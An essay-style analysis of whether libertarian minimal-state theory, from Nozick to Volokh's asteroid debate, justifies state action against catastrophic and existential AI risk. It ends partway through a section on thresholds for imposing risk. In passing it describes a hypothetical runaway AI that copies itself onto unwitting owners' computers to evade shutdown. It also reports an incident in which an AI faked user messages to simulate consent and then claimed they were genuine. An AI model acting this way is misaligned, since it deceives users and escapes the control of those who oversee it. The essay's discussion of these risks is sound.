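# Existential AI risk and the defensive role of the minimal state

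## What is a minimal state for, and what would an AI catastrophe be?

Libertarianism is a family of political theories based on individuals' rights over their own person and property. Some libertarians conclude from these rights that no government is legitimate. Those who accept one, known as minarchists, usually limit it to police, courts and national defense. They developed that position with burglars, swindlers and invading armies in mind. AI researchers have since warned that the most capable AI systems could cause a disaster on the scale of a world war or worse, up to human extinction. Libertarians who want the state only to protect people have to decide whether guarding against this threat counts as defense. The answer depends on why defense is the state's job and how such a disaster would happen.

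### The rights behind the night-watchman state

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case for this limited government in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His minimal state, also known as the night-watchman state, protects people against force, theft, fraud and breach of contract, and does nothing else.

That short list rests on the claim that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and would have them even if no government had ever existed. *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Eric Mack's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that these rights are negative. Each one forbids others to do certain things to a person, but obliges nobody to do anything for that person. Nozick also calls these rights side constraints, meaning that they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even the goal of protecting rights. Suppose a rescuer can stop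 a killer from murdering three people only by killing an innocent fourth person. On Nozick's view the rescuer must not do it, even though fewer people would be murdered.

Nozick's reason is that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. When an official sacrifices a citizen for the good of society, no larger being bears the loss and enjoys the gain. Nozick writes, "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." Mack finds this suggestive rather than compelling. Perhaps nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for others, but a further argument is needed to show that others always wrong him when they impose the sacrifice.

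Nozick derives the limits of the state from the same idea. The state may not tax some people to pay for the health care or schooling of others, because that would use the first group for the benefit of the second. It also may not improve people's morals or protect them from themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* gives the example of a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, which Nozick would have opposed because the risk is the rider's to take.

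Defense passes this test because individuals may already use force to stop an attacker, and may authorize someone else to do it. For Nozick, a government has no moral powers of its own, and what people may do to one another "limits what they may do through the apparatus of a state". The novelist Ayn Rand, who greatly influenced American libertarians in the 1960s, described the state in these terms in *The Nature of Government* (1963). Citizens delegate their right of physical self-defense to a government, which exercises it under objective laws. The police then protect them from criminals, the armed services protect them from foreign invaders, and the courts settle their disputes. On this view, soldiers and police officers do the same kind of work and differ mainly in where the attackers come from.

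A right not to be attacked does not include a right to protection, because protection is a service that somebody has to provide. Nozick and his anarchist opponents agree that people who want this service must, for the most part, buy it. Their theory is therefore much more definite about which uses of force are permissible than about how much protection a government owes anyone.

### Paying for a public good

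A shopkeeper can hire a guard who protects only their shop, but an army that keeps invaders out of a country also protects the residents who did not pay. In *Defense*, the economist Benjamin Zycher describes national defense as a public good because one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for anybody else, and people benefit whether or not they contribute. Each person therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay, which economists call free riding. A private buyer of defense will also stop spending once another dollar buys them less than a dollar's worth of safety, even though that dollar would have protected everyone else too. Total spending is therefore too low, and the textbook remedy is compulsory taxes.

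Zycher considers the textbook case incomplete. Taxation lets a government supply the right amount of defense but gives it little motive to do so, because a political majority can often gain more by spending the money on itself. Spending labeled as defense may also fail to make people safer, or may endanger them by provoking enemies. In Zycher's example, the US Air Force tried for years to end funding for the A-10, which had supported ground troops well, because the aircraft mostly helped the other services.

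Libertarians first question whether the tax is legitimate at all. Nozick held that taxation of earnings is "on a par with forced labor", since it takes hours of a person's life for purposes they did not choose. Scholars disagree about whether this rules out taxing people to fund an army. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's state may tax citizens for police, courts and military. Mack rejects that reading in an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He interprets Nozick's state as a business with customers and shareholders, funded by selling protection. This fits Nozick's view of taxation better, though Mack admits that some of Nozick's wording suggests the contrary.

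It also leaves the free-rider problem unsolved. Mack points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* that Nozick neither affirms nor denies in the book that public goods require forced payment. Around 1980 Mack asked Nozick whether he had foreseen that the book's account of rights might justify taxes for such goods, and Nozick said he had not.

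Mack has since offered an argument for a minimal state that taxes. A surgeon normally needs a patient's consent, but may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, because the duty to obtain consent applies only where consent is feasible. Free riding makes it infeasible to get everyone to agree to pay for defense, so the state may tax people without their consent. The libertarian writer David Gordon, writing for the Mises Institute, objects that the surgeon acts on what the patient would probably want, while the tax collector faces people who are conscious and refusing. This objection is strong for people who sincerely do not want the protection, but weaker for those who want it and hope their neighbors will pay for it.

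Gordon also questions whether the problem is as bad as economists suppose. An inefficiently small supply of defense might still be enough to repel an attack, and people could sign contracts that bind them to pay only if enough others sign. Mack concedes that the tax assessors could leave nobody worse off only if they knew how much protection is worth to each person.

How much government a libertarian accepts may depend on the threat. David Friedman, an economist who would prefer no state at all, devoted a chapter of *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) to national defense and subtitled it "The Hard Problem". In a passage that Henderson (2009) quotes, Friedman says that if voluntary defense against foreign governments turned out not to work, he would leave a tax-funded military in place as the "last vestige of government". He dislikes paying taxes, but "I would rather pay them to Washington than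 to Moscow".

### The anarcho-capitalist objection

Friedman's general position is anarcho-capitalism, the view that private firms should provide protection and that no state, however small, is legitimate. Unhappy customers would change firms much as they now change insurance companies, as Essential Scholars (2023) put it in a chapter on Nozick, whereas a state does not let them switch.

The anarcho-capitalist economist Murray Rothbard objected to even a minimal state on two grounds: it is funded by taxes, which he regarded as theft, and it keeps its monopoly on force by suppressing rival firms that only protect their own clients. Roy Childs made the monopoly objection in a 1969 open letter to Ayn Rand. Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, presents it as a dilemma. If a citizen prefers a rival protection service and the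 government shuts that service down, the government uses force against people who have not attacked anyone. If it leaves the service alone, it becomes one competitor among several and is no longer a state.

Rand's only response was to cancel Childs's subscription to her newsletter, but she had already argued against "competing governments" in her 1963 essay. In her example, Mr. Smith suspects his neighbor, Mr. Jones, of robbing him. Smith's police go to Jones's house and are met at the door by Jones's police, who do not recognize their authority. Rand left the reader to imagine what happens next. Anarcho-capitalists reply that the firms would have agreed on an arbitrator in advance, because fighting is expensive and drives customers away.

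Nozick accepted that reply but argued that a state would still emerge. In his story, people without a government hire protection firms. Because two clients of the same firm can settle a quarrel more cheaply than clients of different firms, customers drift toward the largest, and one firm or federation of firms comes to dominate each region. Some independents, however, insist on enforcing their rights themselves, by methods that might punish the firm's innocent clients. Nozick allows the dominant firm to forbid methods that are too risky or of unproven reliability, provided that it compensates the people whom the ban disadvantages. The natural compensation is protection against its own clients, free or at a reduced price. By extending its protection to the independents, the firm becomes a minimal state, according to Nozick without violating anyone's rights.

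Rothbard, in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, answered that no state has ever begun like this. The states whose origins are known began in conquest. He also thought that if acts could be forbidden because they are risky, there would be no stopping point short of tyranny. Warren accepts that one firm could come to dominate a region but doubts that it would, and rejects Nozick's final step from dominance to statehood.

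Anarcho-capitalists deny that any state may act, but they still believe that people, and the firms they hire, may use force against an aggressor. Like defenders of the minimal state, they therefore have to settle which activities involving AI amount to aggression. The two camps disagree about who may do the enforcing and how to pay for it.

### Three routes to disaster

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the dangers of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts worked on its second edition, which came out on February 3, 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

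A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large but survivable harm, such as a cyberattack on hospitals and power plants, while an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. For a theory of rights, the two differ in more than scale. Survivors of a catastrophe can sue, and the police can look for the culprit, but after extinction there is no victim left to compensate and no court to order the payment.

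Nozick held that rights are side constraints, but he hoped "largely to avoid" the question of whether people may violate them to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Warren gives the example of a Professor Evil, whose machine will destroy reality at the press of a button. Believers in natural rights disagree about whether such a case justifies an exception. Someone could argue for restrictions on AI on this ground alone, but they would be arguing for suspending the ordinary rules in an emergency. Someone arguing from defense has to show that a minimal state could act within those rules.

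Whether it can do so may depend on who or what causes the harm. The safety report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Systemic risks include effects on the labor market, which are outside the role of a state that only protects people against force and fraud. Malicious use has to be divided by who is responsible, since minarchists send soldiers against foreign enemies and police against criminals. Malfunctions matter here because they include loss of control.

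**A hostile state.** A government could use AI as a weapon against another country, for example to disable its power grid or to design a pathogen. State-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations by February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. At that time, AI helped most with the preparatory stages of an attack.

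**Misuse by private persons.** Criminals, terrorists or lone individuals could do similar things for their own ends, and AI lowers the skill they need. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which discusses the February report, notes that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, up from 10% in early 2024. A society would survive attacks of that kind. The worse fear is an engineered disease, and Inside Privacy lists laboratory instructions for biological and chemical threats among what AI systems can produce.

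**Loss of control.** An AI system might pursue aims that its makers did not intend, and they might be unable to stop it. The evidence from February 2026 is less direct here. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on the German technology site heise online, AI systems had become better at operating on their own, and the risk of losing control of them remained. Greater autonomy is a condition for this kind of disaster, not an example of it. Unlike the other routes, this one need not involve a human attacker. The developer may mean well, live in the same country as the victims and die with them.

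A minimal state exists to protect people from those who would violate their rights, and the clearest example is an invading army. Does that task include protecting people from an AI disaster, even one caused by a private citizen or by a machine that nobody meant to release? If so, what may the state do? It could take defensive measures, such as securing software or stockpiling vaccines, which leave everyone free to build AI. Or it could restrict development with licenses, caps or bans on frontier AI, which would mean using force against companies that have not yet harmed anyone.

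## Does national defense cover a catastrophe that no enemy intends?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, opposes almost every proposed AI law, including rules on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation, and pauses and bans on AI development. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) he makes one exception, for catastrophic risks. He wants the state to help manage them, and one of his reasons is that states exist partly to provide national defense.

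Ball calls himself a classical liberal, meaning someone with libertarian impulses who also accepts that the state should provide for defense, invest in infrastructure and keep conditions stable for business. That is more than a night-watchman state would do, but his argument from defense relies only on a task that minarchists accept.

### The argument from defense

Ball gives the argument in two sentences. National defense is a main reason for having a state, so catastrophic risks "necessarily implicate Leviathan", Leviathan being the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. He skips a step between the two. Written out in full, the argument runs:

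1. One of the main reasons for having a state is that it provides national defense.
2. Protecting people from an AI catastrophe is a form of national defense.
3. So protecting people from an AI catastrophe is a proper task of the state.

Ball leaves out the second line, and his examples make it look obvious. He writes that AI systems might let malicious people carry out devastating cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, and he thinks biological weapons will probably become a real problem soon. In each case somebody attacks somebody else, and soldiers and police exist to stop attackers.

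Ball gives three other reasons for his exception. The first is that catastrophes are very bad. The second is that companies have little incentive to prevent damage far larger than they could ever pay for. The third is that security agencies will take an interest in dangerous models whatever anyone thinks, so people who distrust the state should set limits on its role before it acts. These reasons give a minarchist little support for the exception, so the case has to rest on defense alone. The minimal state doesn't fund hospitals, even though cancer is also very bad. The point about companies is a standard market failure argument, which economists use to justify many programs that minarchists reject. Predicting that security agencies will get involved doesn't show that their involvement is legitimate.

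Ball restricts his conclusion to "human misuse or abuse of an advanced AI system". He excludes existential risk, which he describes as the notion that the AI itself will want to kill or enslave humanity. He is skeptical of this idea but grants that he cannot prove a negative.

This limit confuses the size of a disaster with its cause. A terrorist who releases an engineered virus might end civilization, which would be both an existential disaster and a case of misuse. Conversely, an AI system that manages a power grid might black out a country for a month without anyone intending it. That would also be a catastrophe, but Ball's definition excludes it because no human misused anything. People could also lose control of an AI system that has no hostility toward them.

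Whether the argument supports the limit depends on what "defense" means in the second line. If it means stopping people who attack others, the limit follows, because a runaway system has no human attacker behind it. But then the state's authority extends primarily to attackers, and a company that sells a model to the public has not attacked anyone, even if a criminal later misuses the model. Ball wants rules for the companies, so he needs a further argument to justify them.

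If defense instead means protecting the population from destruction too large for individuals to handle, it covers the companies more easily. But there is no longer a basis for limiting it to misuse, since a runaway system could kill as many people as a terrorist. Ball leaves out loss of control because he doubts it will happen, so a reader who accepted this meaning of defense and thought loss of control likely would have to extend the conclusion to cover it.

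However, the broader meaning has a drawback for libertarians, because a state that protects people from all large-scale destruction must also protect them from volcanoes, natural epidemics and objects falling from space.

### An asteroid violates nobody's rights

In February 2011 Sasha Volokh, a law professor, agreed with another contributor to the group blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the Constitution allows the US government to tax people to protect the Earth from an asteroid. But in *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (2011) he argued that there is a good case for calling such a tax morally illegitimate.

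Volokh starts from the claim that taxation violates people's rights. He thinks a government may still tax people if doing so protects their rights to a greater extent, and this is how he justifies taxes for police, courts and the military. But an asteroid that kills people does not violate their rights, any more than lightning or a falling tree does. On this reasoning, a tax to stop the asteroid would violate rights without protecting any, however many lives were at stake.

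The economist Bryan Caplan had raised the asteroid case with Volokh as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a view by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Volokh replied that this "doesn't work against someone who's willing to be absurd", and that he might be willing. He did not claim to be comfortable with this position, which he compared to his belief that patents are highly useful but morally unjustifiable, and he said he was open to persuasion.

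He also allowed an exception. If news of the asteroid would lead looters and others to violate people's rights on a large scale, the government could tax people to prevent those violations. The exception would not apply if the public did not know that the asteroid was coming, so on this view the legitimacy of averting the catastrophe depends on whether people know about it.

The looting exception would be easy to meet for AI, because the danger is already publicly debated and a long failure of power or banking could well cause disorder. But a famine or flood would meet it just as easily. If the state may prevent any disaster that might lead to looting, it may run most of the relief programs that minarchists exclude. The exception is therefore a weak basis for arguing that protection from AI is different from disaster relief.

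Volokh's post started a quarrel among bloggers, and TaxProf Blog recorded it in a list of nine posts. The economist Brad DeLong called Volokh's post proof that America's libertarians were "completely insane". Ilya Somin, another contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, wrote a post on libertarianism and asteroid defense, then accused DeLong in the title of a second post of misrepresenting his position.

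The economist Robert Murphy defended Volokh for the Mises Institute in *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse*. Murphy argued that it is wrong to kill a healthy person and use the organs to save three patients, because being killed for a heart is an injustice and dying of heart disease is not. He saw taxing people to stop an asteroid as the same wrong on a larger scale, since it uses theft to prevent deaths from natural causes. He asked anyone who finds this insane to imagine Martians who threaten to blow up the Earth unless humans torture 1,000 infants to death. Even people who would tax others to save the world might hesitate to do that.

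The comparison shows that most people recognize some limit on what they may do to prevent extinction, but it does not show that taxation exceeds that limit, since torture is far worse than a tax. Murphy's follow-up is more useful here because he did not accept Volokh's defense of taxes for police and courts either. As an anarcho-capitalist in Rothbard's tradition, he regards those taxes as theft too. He also reported that David Friedman disagrees with him, granting that such a tax violates rights but hoping that people will impose it anyway.

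Murphy thought that people could pay for asteroid defense without taxes. They would each pledge, say, $100 to whichever company averted the danger, payable if 95% of a listed group of astronomers and physicists agreed that it had succeeded. If 100 million people joined, the prize would be $10 billion, and investors would back the companies with the best chance of winning it. This scheme suits asteroids better than AI. Astronomers can compute an asteroid's path, and everyone can see afterwards that it missed. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and if no disaster comes, nobody can tell whether the prize-winner prevented it. AI companies also profit from continuing their work, while nobody earns money by letting an asteroid hit. A fund that paid AI companies to stop would have to offer more than their customers do, and the payments would attract new companies that also wanted to be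 paid to stop.

Other writers in the free-market tradition do not share Volokh's reservation. An article from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, argues that anyone who wants the government to provide true public goods should want it to stop asteroids. According to Mises Wire's *Keep Your Laws Off My Asteroid!*, the economist Alex Tabarrok also counts asteroid defense among the few public goods he supports. The Mises Wire article rejects this, arguing that a government that cannot protect people from street criminals should not be in charge of the planet.

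The two camps disagree about what entitles the state to defend people. Tabarrok thinks it is enough that protection is valuable and that people cannot easily buy it individually, while Volokh thinks there must also be a person who would violate somebody's rights. Protection against an invading army meets both conditions, so libertarians who accept national defense have seldom had to choose between them, but protection against an asteroid meets only Tabarrok's.

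### Asteroid, army or factory

Protection from an AI disaster is a public good in the same way as protection from an asteroid. Whether it also meets Volokh's condition is an open question. A terrorist who uses AI to spread a disease plainly violates the victims' rights, but loss of control over an AI is harder to classify.

A runaway AI system, like an asteroid, would kill without anyone intending it, and nobody could punish it or expect it to feel remorse. If these features put a threat outside national defense, a government could use taxes to stockpile vaccines against a virus that a terrorist might release, but not against the same virus if a runaway system might release it. The government would have to know who or what would release the virus before it could know whether the stockpile was legitimate.

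But an asteroid arrives whatever people do, whereas an AI system exists because a company designed, trained and ran it. A tree that falls in a storm, to use Volokh's example, violates nobody's rights. If its owner had sawed halfway through the trunk and left it leaning over the neighbor's bedroom, the neighbor would have a complaint against the owner, though not against the tree. Similarly, Volokh's objection would not apply if a mining company towed an asteroid toward the Earth to extract its metals and might lose control of it on the way, even though nobody at the company wanted it to hit anything.

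Prevention also requires something different when people create the danger, as they do with AI. Deflecting a natural asteroid requires some people to work and others to pay them, and the libertarian theory of rights imposes no duty to do either. The mining company need only leave the asteroid where it was, and AI developers need only refrain from building the dangerous machine. A right not to be killed by someone else's machine therefore fits the theory as it stands.

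Destroying an asteroid violates no one's rights, but an AI company consists of people with rights over their own labor and property. A state that stops them has to show that they had no right to do what they were doing. Because people create the risk from AI, the state has someone it can legitimately defend others against, but those people also have grounds to object.

Volokh and Nozick would handle the objection differently because they justify the state differently. Volokh allows the state to violate some rights if doing so protects rights to a greater extent. Nozick calls this structure a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejects it. Such a principle would permit a sheriff to punish a person he knows to be innocent in order to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights. So although Volokh seems stricter about asteroids than most people, his principle allows the state to do more to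 AI companies than Nozick's does. If a ban would prevent billions of killings, Volokh's principle could support it even if it wronged the companies. Nozick would require the state to show that the ban did not wrong them, unless he made an exception for catastrophe.

Of the possible comparisons for a runaway AI system, an invading army best fits the word "defense." The system might act with a purpose, adapt to countermeasures and spread to computers in many countries, and a government would probably fight it with its military and intelligence services. But no foreign government would have sent it, so there would be nobody to deter or negotiate with. It is also unclear whether a machine can violate rights, since that may require understanding that others have them. A minarchist does not need to settle this, because people may defend themselves either way. If the system can violate rights, it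 is an aggressor, and otherwise it is more like a tiger that has escaped from a private zoo, where people may shoot the tiger and hold the zookeeper responsible.

The zookeeper example leads to the closest comparison, a factory whose owner runs the boiler well above its safe pressure beside a row of houses. The owner does not want an explosion and may die in it. The explosion would be neither an invasion nor a natural disaster, and a libertarian court would hold the owner liable for the damage.

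Recklessness requires that the owner knew of the danger or should have known. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Reason's *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026). His statement makes it hard for a developer to claim that the danger was unforeseeable. It does not show that Anthropic was careless, because Hubinger was giving a personal estimate and also said he believed his company was trying its best.

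If the factory is the right comparison, loss of control is a matter for courts and police before it is one for the army. This matters less than it sounds for the minimal state, because police and soldiers both act on people's right to protect themselves. A runaway system doesn't qualify under the narrow reading of "national defense", which requires an enemy, but the right that makes national defense legitimate does cover it, because somebody's conduct would have killed people who never agreed to the danger. Courts usually act after the harm, though, which is too late for an extinction. Whether the state may stop the owner before any harm occurs is a separate and harder question.

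### Attackers who are not to blame

The comparison with a reckless factory does not cover a developer who takes every known precaution and loses control anyway. This developer has done nothing blameworthy. If the state may use force only against wrongdoers, it could not use it here, and the developer's victims would be no better protected than the victims of the asteroid.

In chapter 3 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick calls people like this innocent threats. An innocent threat plays a part in causing harm and would be an aggressor if he had chosen that part. In Nozick's example, somebody throws a man down a deep well, and his falling body will crush a person at the bottom. The falling man would survive the landing, but the person below has a ray gun that can disintegrate him in the air. Nozick asks whether the person below may use it.

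Libertarian rules usually forbid violence against innocent people, but Nozick held that a ban on aggression does not rule out force against someone who is a threat, "even though he is innocent and deserves no retribution". He added that different principles must govern such cases but did not work them out.

Defense differs from punishment because it requires only a threat, not guilt. Defensive force seems easier to justify against a careful developer than against the falling man, who was thrown. The developer chose to build the system, though he did not choose to harm anyone. Force against the system itself is even easier to justify. If the system is only a machine, destroying it damages property, and if it is some kind of person, it is at worst an innocent threat.

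Nozick's example therefore supports drastic action once a system is out of control. Officials could cut the power to a data center or wipe the servers, even if the owner had acted in good faith. But the man in the well is already falling, while a company training a new model is more like someone who stands near the edge and might slip. People may not shoot someone just for standing near a well, so the example does not by itself justify forbidding companies to begin training.

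Force against a runaway system would also hurt bystanders. Nozick also discussed such people, whom he called innocent shields. They threaten nobody but stand where the only available defense will hit them. He imagined aggressors who strap innocent people to the front of their tanks. Murphy used a similar case to explain how he differs from Volokh. If an enemy ties an innocent person to a missile and fires it at a city, Volokh would presumably allow the defenders to shoot it down, because the enemy has made some killing unavoidable. Murphy disagrees with the principle behind this, that one may violate a person's rights to prevent greater violations.

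A runaway AI system might have many more innocent shields than the tank in Nozick's example. It could copy itself onto computers whose owners don't know it is there, and some of those computers might also run a hospital's records. A state could hardly stop it without damaging innocent people's property. The state can pay for damaged property afterwards, but it cannot compensate someone killed while strapped to a tank. If patients die because a hospital loses its records, the AI case is as bad as Nozick's.

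Nozick asked whether a person who may use force against an innocent threat becomes an innocent threat himself, so that the other may justifiably fight back. If so, both could be fighting in self-defense. A careful developer whose servers the police have come to wipe might then claim the same right to use force that the police claim. His case is weaker if destroying the servers costs him only money, but he may still have one. Nozick wrote that he would "tiptoe around these incredibly difficult issues", and that any view built on nonaggression must resolve them at some point.

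### Libertarians who deny the danger

These puzzles do not arise for many libertarians, because they do not believe that AI threatens human survival. The subject came up repeatedly in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger wrote his estimate in support of Coxon.

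One objection is that the alarm lacks evidence. Neil Chilson makes it in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reads the book as claiming that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. He replies that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers a string of thought experiments instead.

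This is a fair demand to make of a claim of inevitability, but the argument from defense needs much less. Governments keep armies against invasions that are merely possible, and no minarchist insists on proof that an invasion is certain. There is also some real-world evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, documented 1,664 loss-of-control incidents in 2026, according to Reason's *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?* (2026). In one of them, an AI system inserted fake messages from its user into a conversation to simulate the user's consent, then told the user that the messages were genuine. Such incidents are far less serious than extinction, but they show AI systems acting against their users' wishes, which is what the thought experiments predicted on a larger scale.

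Robby Soave, who wrote Reason's article on AI doom, also rejects the fear, as well as the theory of Elon Musk and others that the alarm is a coordinated "psyop". He asks how anyone arrived at 10%, and whether the estimate accounted for the lives a superintelligence might save or its use against a hostile country's AI. He suspects that talk of danger could be a form of marketing. He also notes that Anthropic asked the federal government for restrictions that would bind both it and its competitors, and compares this with Meta's support for social media rules that might entrench its own products.

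Suspicion about motives is reasonable, but a company can profit from a true warning. Soave's question about lives saved also fits oddly in a libertarian argument. If Nozick is right that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss, a developer cannot justify risking a stranger's life by pointing to other people who might be cured. The developer would at least have to show that the stranger stands to gain, and Nozick would normally want the stranger's consent as well.

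Soave concedes that if the risk of extinction really were above 10%, most people would not want the companies to go ahead. His disagreement with Hubinger is therefore largely about how high the risk is.

Marc Hyden, in the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), compares fear of AI to failed prophecies such as the supposed Mayan prediction that the world would end on December 21, 2012. Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust the next one if the listener has no other way to judge it, but a weak reason to think that extinction cannot happen, because nobody would be left to record a prophecy that came true. People who worry about AI can also at least describe how the catastrophe would happen, which the Mayan calendar did not.

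Two writers for the libertarian Cato Institute worry less about the size of the danger than about the response to it. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, argues that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. Schlott (2026), in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, distrusts any issue about which everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate". Sudden passion has often preceded bad laws, but it is weak evidence of whether the danger is real.

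Steven Greenhut, who cited the count of incidents in Reason, argues that government is too incompetent to regulate AI. He writes that regulators struggle to fix the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, so they cannot control systems that baffle their own creators. The Mises Wire article on asteroids raised the same objection, which also applies to the armies that minarchists fund anyway. The objection is strongest against detailed rules that require officials to understand how a model works. A flat ban requires far less understanding, although it would do more damage if the fear turned out to be mistaken. If even the creators do not understand their systems, that is some reason to worry about the systems as well as the regulators.

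Ball had already criticized this approach in May. Libertarians, he wrote, have mostly defaulted to denying that catastrophic risks exist, and have played them down in "increasingly rococo ways" as the risks became clearer. He thinks this gains a little time at best. Once security officials grasp what frontier AI can do, they will try to monopolize it, and those who denied the problem will have no proposal of their own for limiting the state. Ball was warning about misuse, but his argument applies equally to loss of control, which he sets aside as unlikely.

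## When does exposing people to a risk violate their rights?

Libertarian rights forbid killing and stealing, but a company may risk everyone's lives without anyone dying or losing property. A state that steps in beforehand therefore has to treat imposing the risk as a wrong in itself. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick tried to work out when imposing a risk is wrong, but he did not arrive at a complete rule. Any rule for AI has to deal with the problems that prevented him from finding one.

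### Why not let people pay for the harm they do?

Nozick calls an act a boundary crossing if it intrudes on another's person or property without consent. He first considers allowing every boundary crossing as long as the person responsible pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim, in the victim's own view, no worse off than before. A company could then run any risk it liked, provided it paid for the damage.

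One objection to letting people act first and pay compensation afterwards is that the price would be unfair. Suppose a factory owner would pay up to $1,000 to dump ash on a neighbor's field, and the neighbor would accept $100. If they bargained, they would settle on a price between the two. If the owner may dump first and pay afterwards, full compensation is only $100, and the owner keeps the whole benefit of the deal. Nozick uses "market compensation" for the price that bargaining would have produced, and he thinks the best way to discover it is to let people bargain.

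Nozick's main objection to allowing assault whenever the attacker compensates the victim is that people would live in fear. A man who hears that somebody slipped outside a house, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person lucky. But if a stranger announced that he might break the man's arm next month and would pay $2,000 if he did, the man would spend the month afraid. Compensating victims does not remove this harm, because people who are never attacked are also afraid, and nobody compensates them. No single attacker caused their fear, which comes from living under rules that allow such attacks. Nozick therefore treats assault as a wrong with a public component, which people may forbid outright. Payment may be enough when someone takes a car, because owners who know they will be paid for the car and the inconvenience do not live in dread.

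This argument makes the case for an AI ban depend on how afraid the public is. It would not justify banning a dangerous company that nobody had heard of. Nozick saw part of this problem. He wondered whether people who grew up among random dangers would get used to them, and he asked in a footnote whether a risk-taker could hand out tranquilizers instead of money. He also held that fear counts only if the feared act crosses a boundary, so people who dread their neighbor's religion have no claim against the neighbor. But this limit does not help with risk, because the dispute is about whether exposing somebody to a risk crosses a boundary.

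Some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and extinction is as clear a case as any. Nozick notes that a rule allowing such injuries on condition of compensation would amount to a ban, because nobody could meet that condition. However, this reasoning does not cover acts that only might kill people. Every driver has a tiny chance of killing a stranger, and a rule against imposing any chance of death would ban all driving.

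### The missing cutoff

In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, David Sobel raises this problem for libertarians generally. Their theory traditionally gives people such strong protection against any infringement that it seems to rule out mildly toxic pollution and planes flying overhead. Sobel examines the most sophisticated attempts to allow such trivial risks within the theory and finds all of them flawed.

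Nozick asks how small the chance of violating a right must be before taking that chance no longer counts as a violation. A single cutoff for every harm would be crude, since a 1% chance of a stubbed toe matters less than a 1% chance of death. He therefore considers a test on which an act violates a person's rights if the expected harm to that person, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity, reaches some fixed value.

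Suppose a risk violates someone's rights when its expected harm reaches a fixed limit. If a life is valued at $7 million, close to figures that US regulators have used, a 1 in 7 million chance of death counts as $1 of expected harm. The natural choice for the limit is the smallest harm that violates someone's rights when it is certain to happen. If that were $1, a thief could take 99 cents without violating anybody's rights. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. With a limit of a penny, any act with at least a 1 in 700 million chance of killing a particular person would violate that person's rights, and a limit set by the pin would be lower still. Because the tradition treats no theft as too small to count, the limit approaches zero. At a limit of zero, people could do nothing that might hurt somebody.

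Nozick suspected that it might be a mistake to look for a threshold probability of harm at which imposing a risk violates rights, because any threshold except 0 or 1 seems arbitrary. A better theory might classify risky acts by some other feature, but he knew of none that worked. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits coercion only to prevent harm to others, does not set a threshold either.

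Regulators set numerical limits on acceptable risk. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the US Environmental Protection Agency accepts a lifetime risk of death between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for the people most exposed to a contaminated site, and the Food and Drug Administration has traditionally used 1 in a million for cancer-causing substances in food. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) recommends a threshold that is extremely low but above zero, since zero would lead to paralysis. It recommends blocking plans above the threshold and discouraging those below it in proportion to their risk. These thresholds are workable, but they do not settle the question for a natural-rights theorist, because if rights exist before governments do, an agency cannot fix their limits by convention.

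*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that unavoidable natural risks do not normally excuse avoidable ones. It is responding to the view that an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks that people cannot avoid. One such natural risk is extinction by asteroid, which the paper estimates at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their agreement could not defend itself by observing that far more people die of natural causes.

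Nozick had no rule for which risks violate rights, so he listed three ways people might respond to a risky act. They could forbid it and punish it even when nobody gets hurt, allow it if the risk-taker compensates whoever is actually harmed, or allow it if the risk-taker compensates everyone exposed to the danger, harmed or not.

### One thousand developers

Suppose 1,000 companies each train one AI system, and each system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system causes extinction is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000, or about 1%, even though each company can truthfully describe its own risk as tiny.

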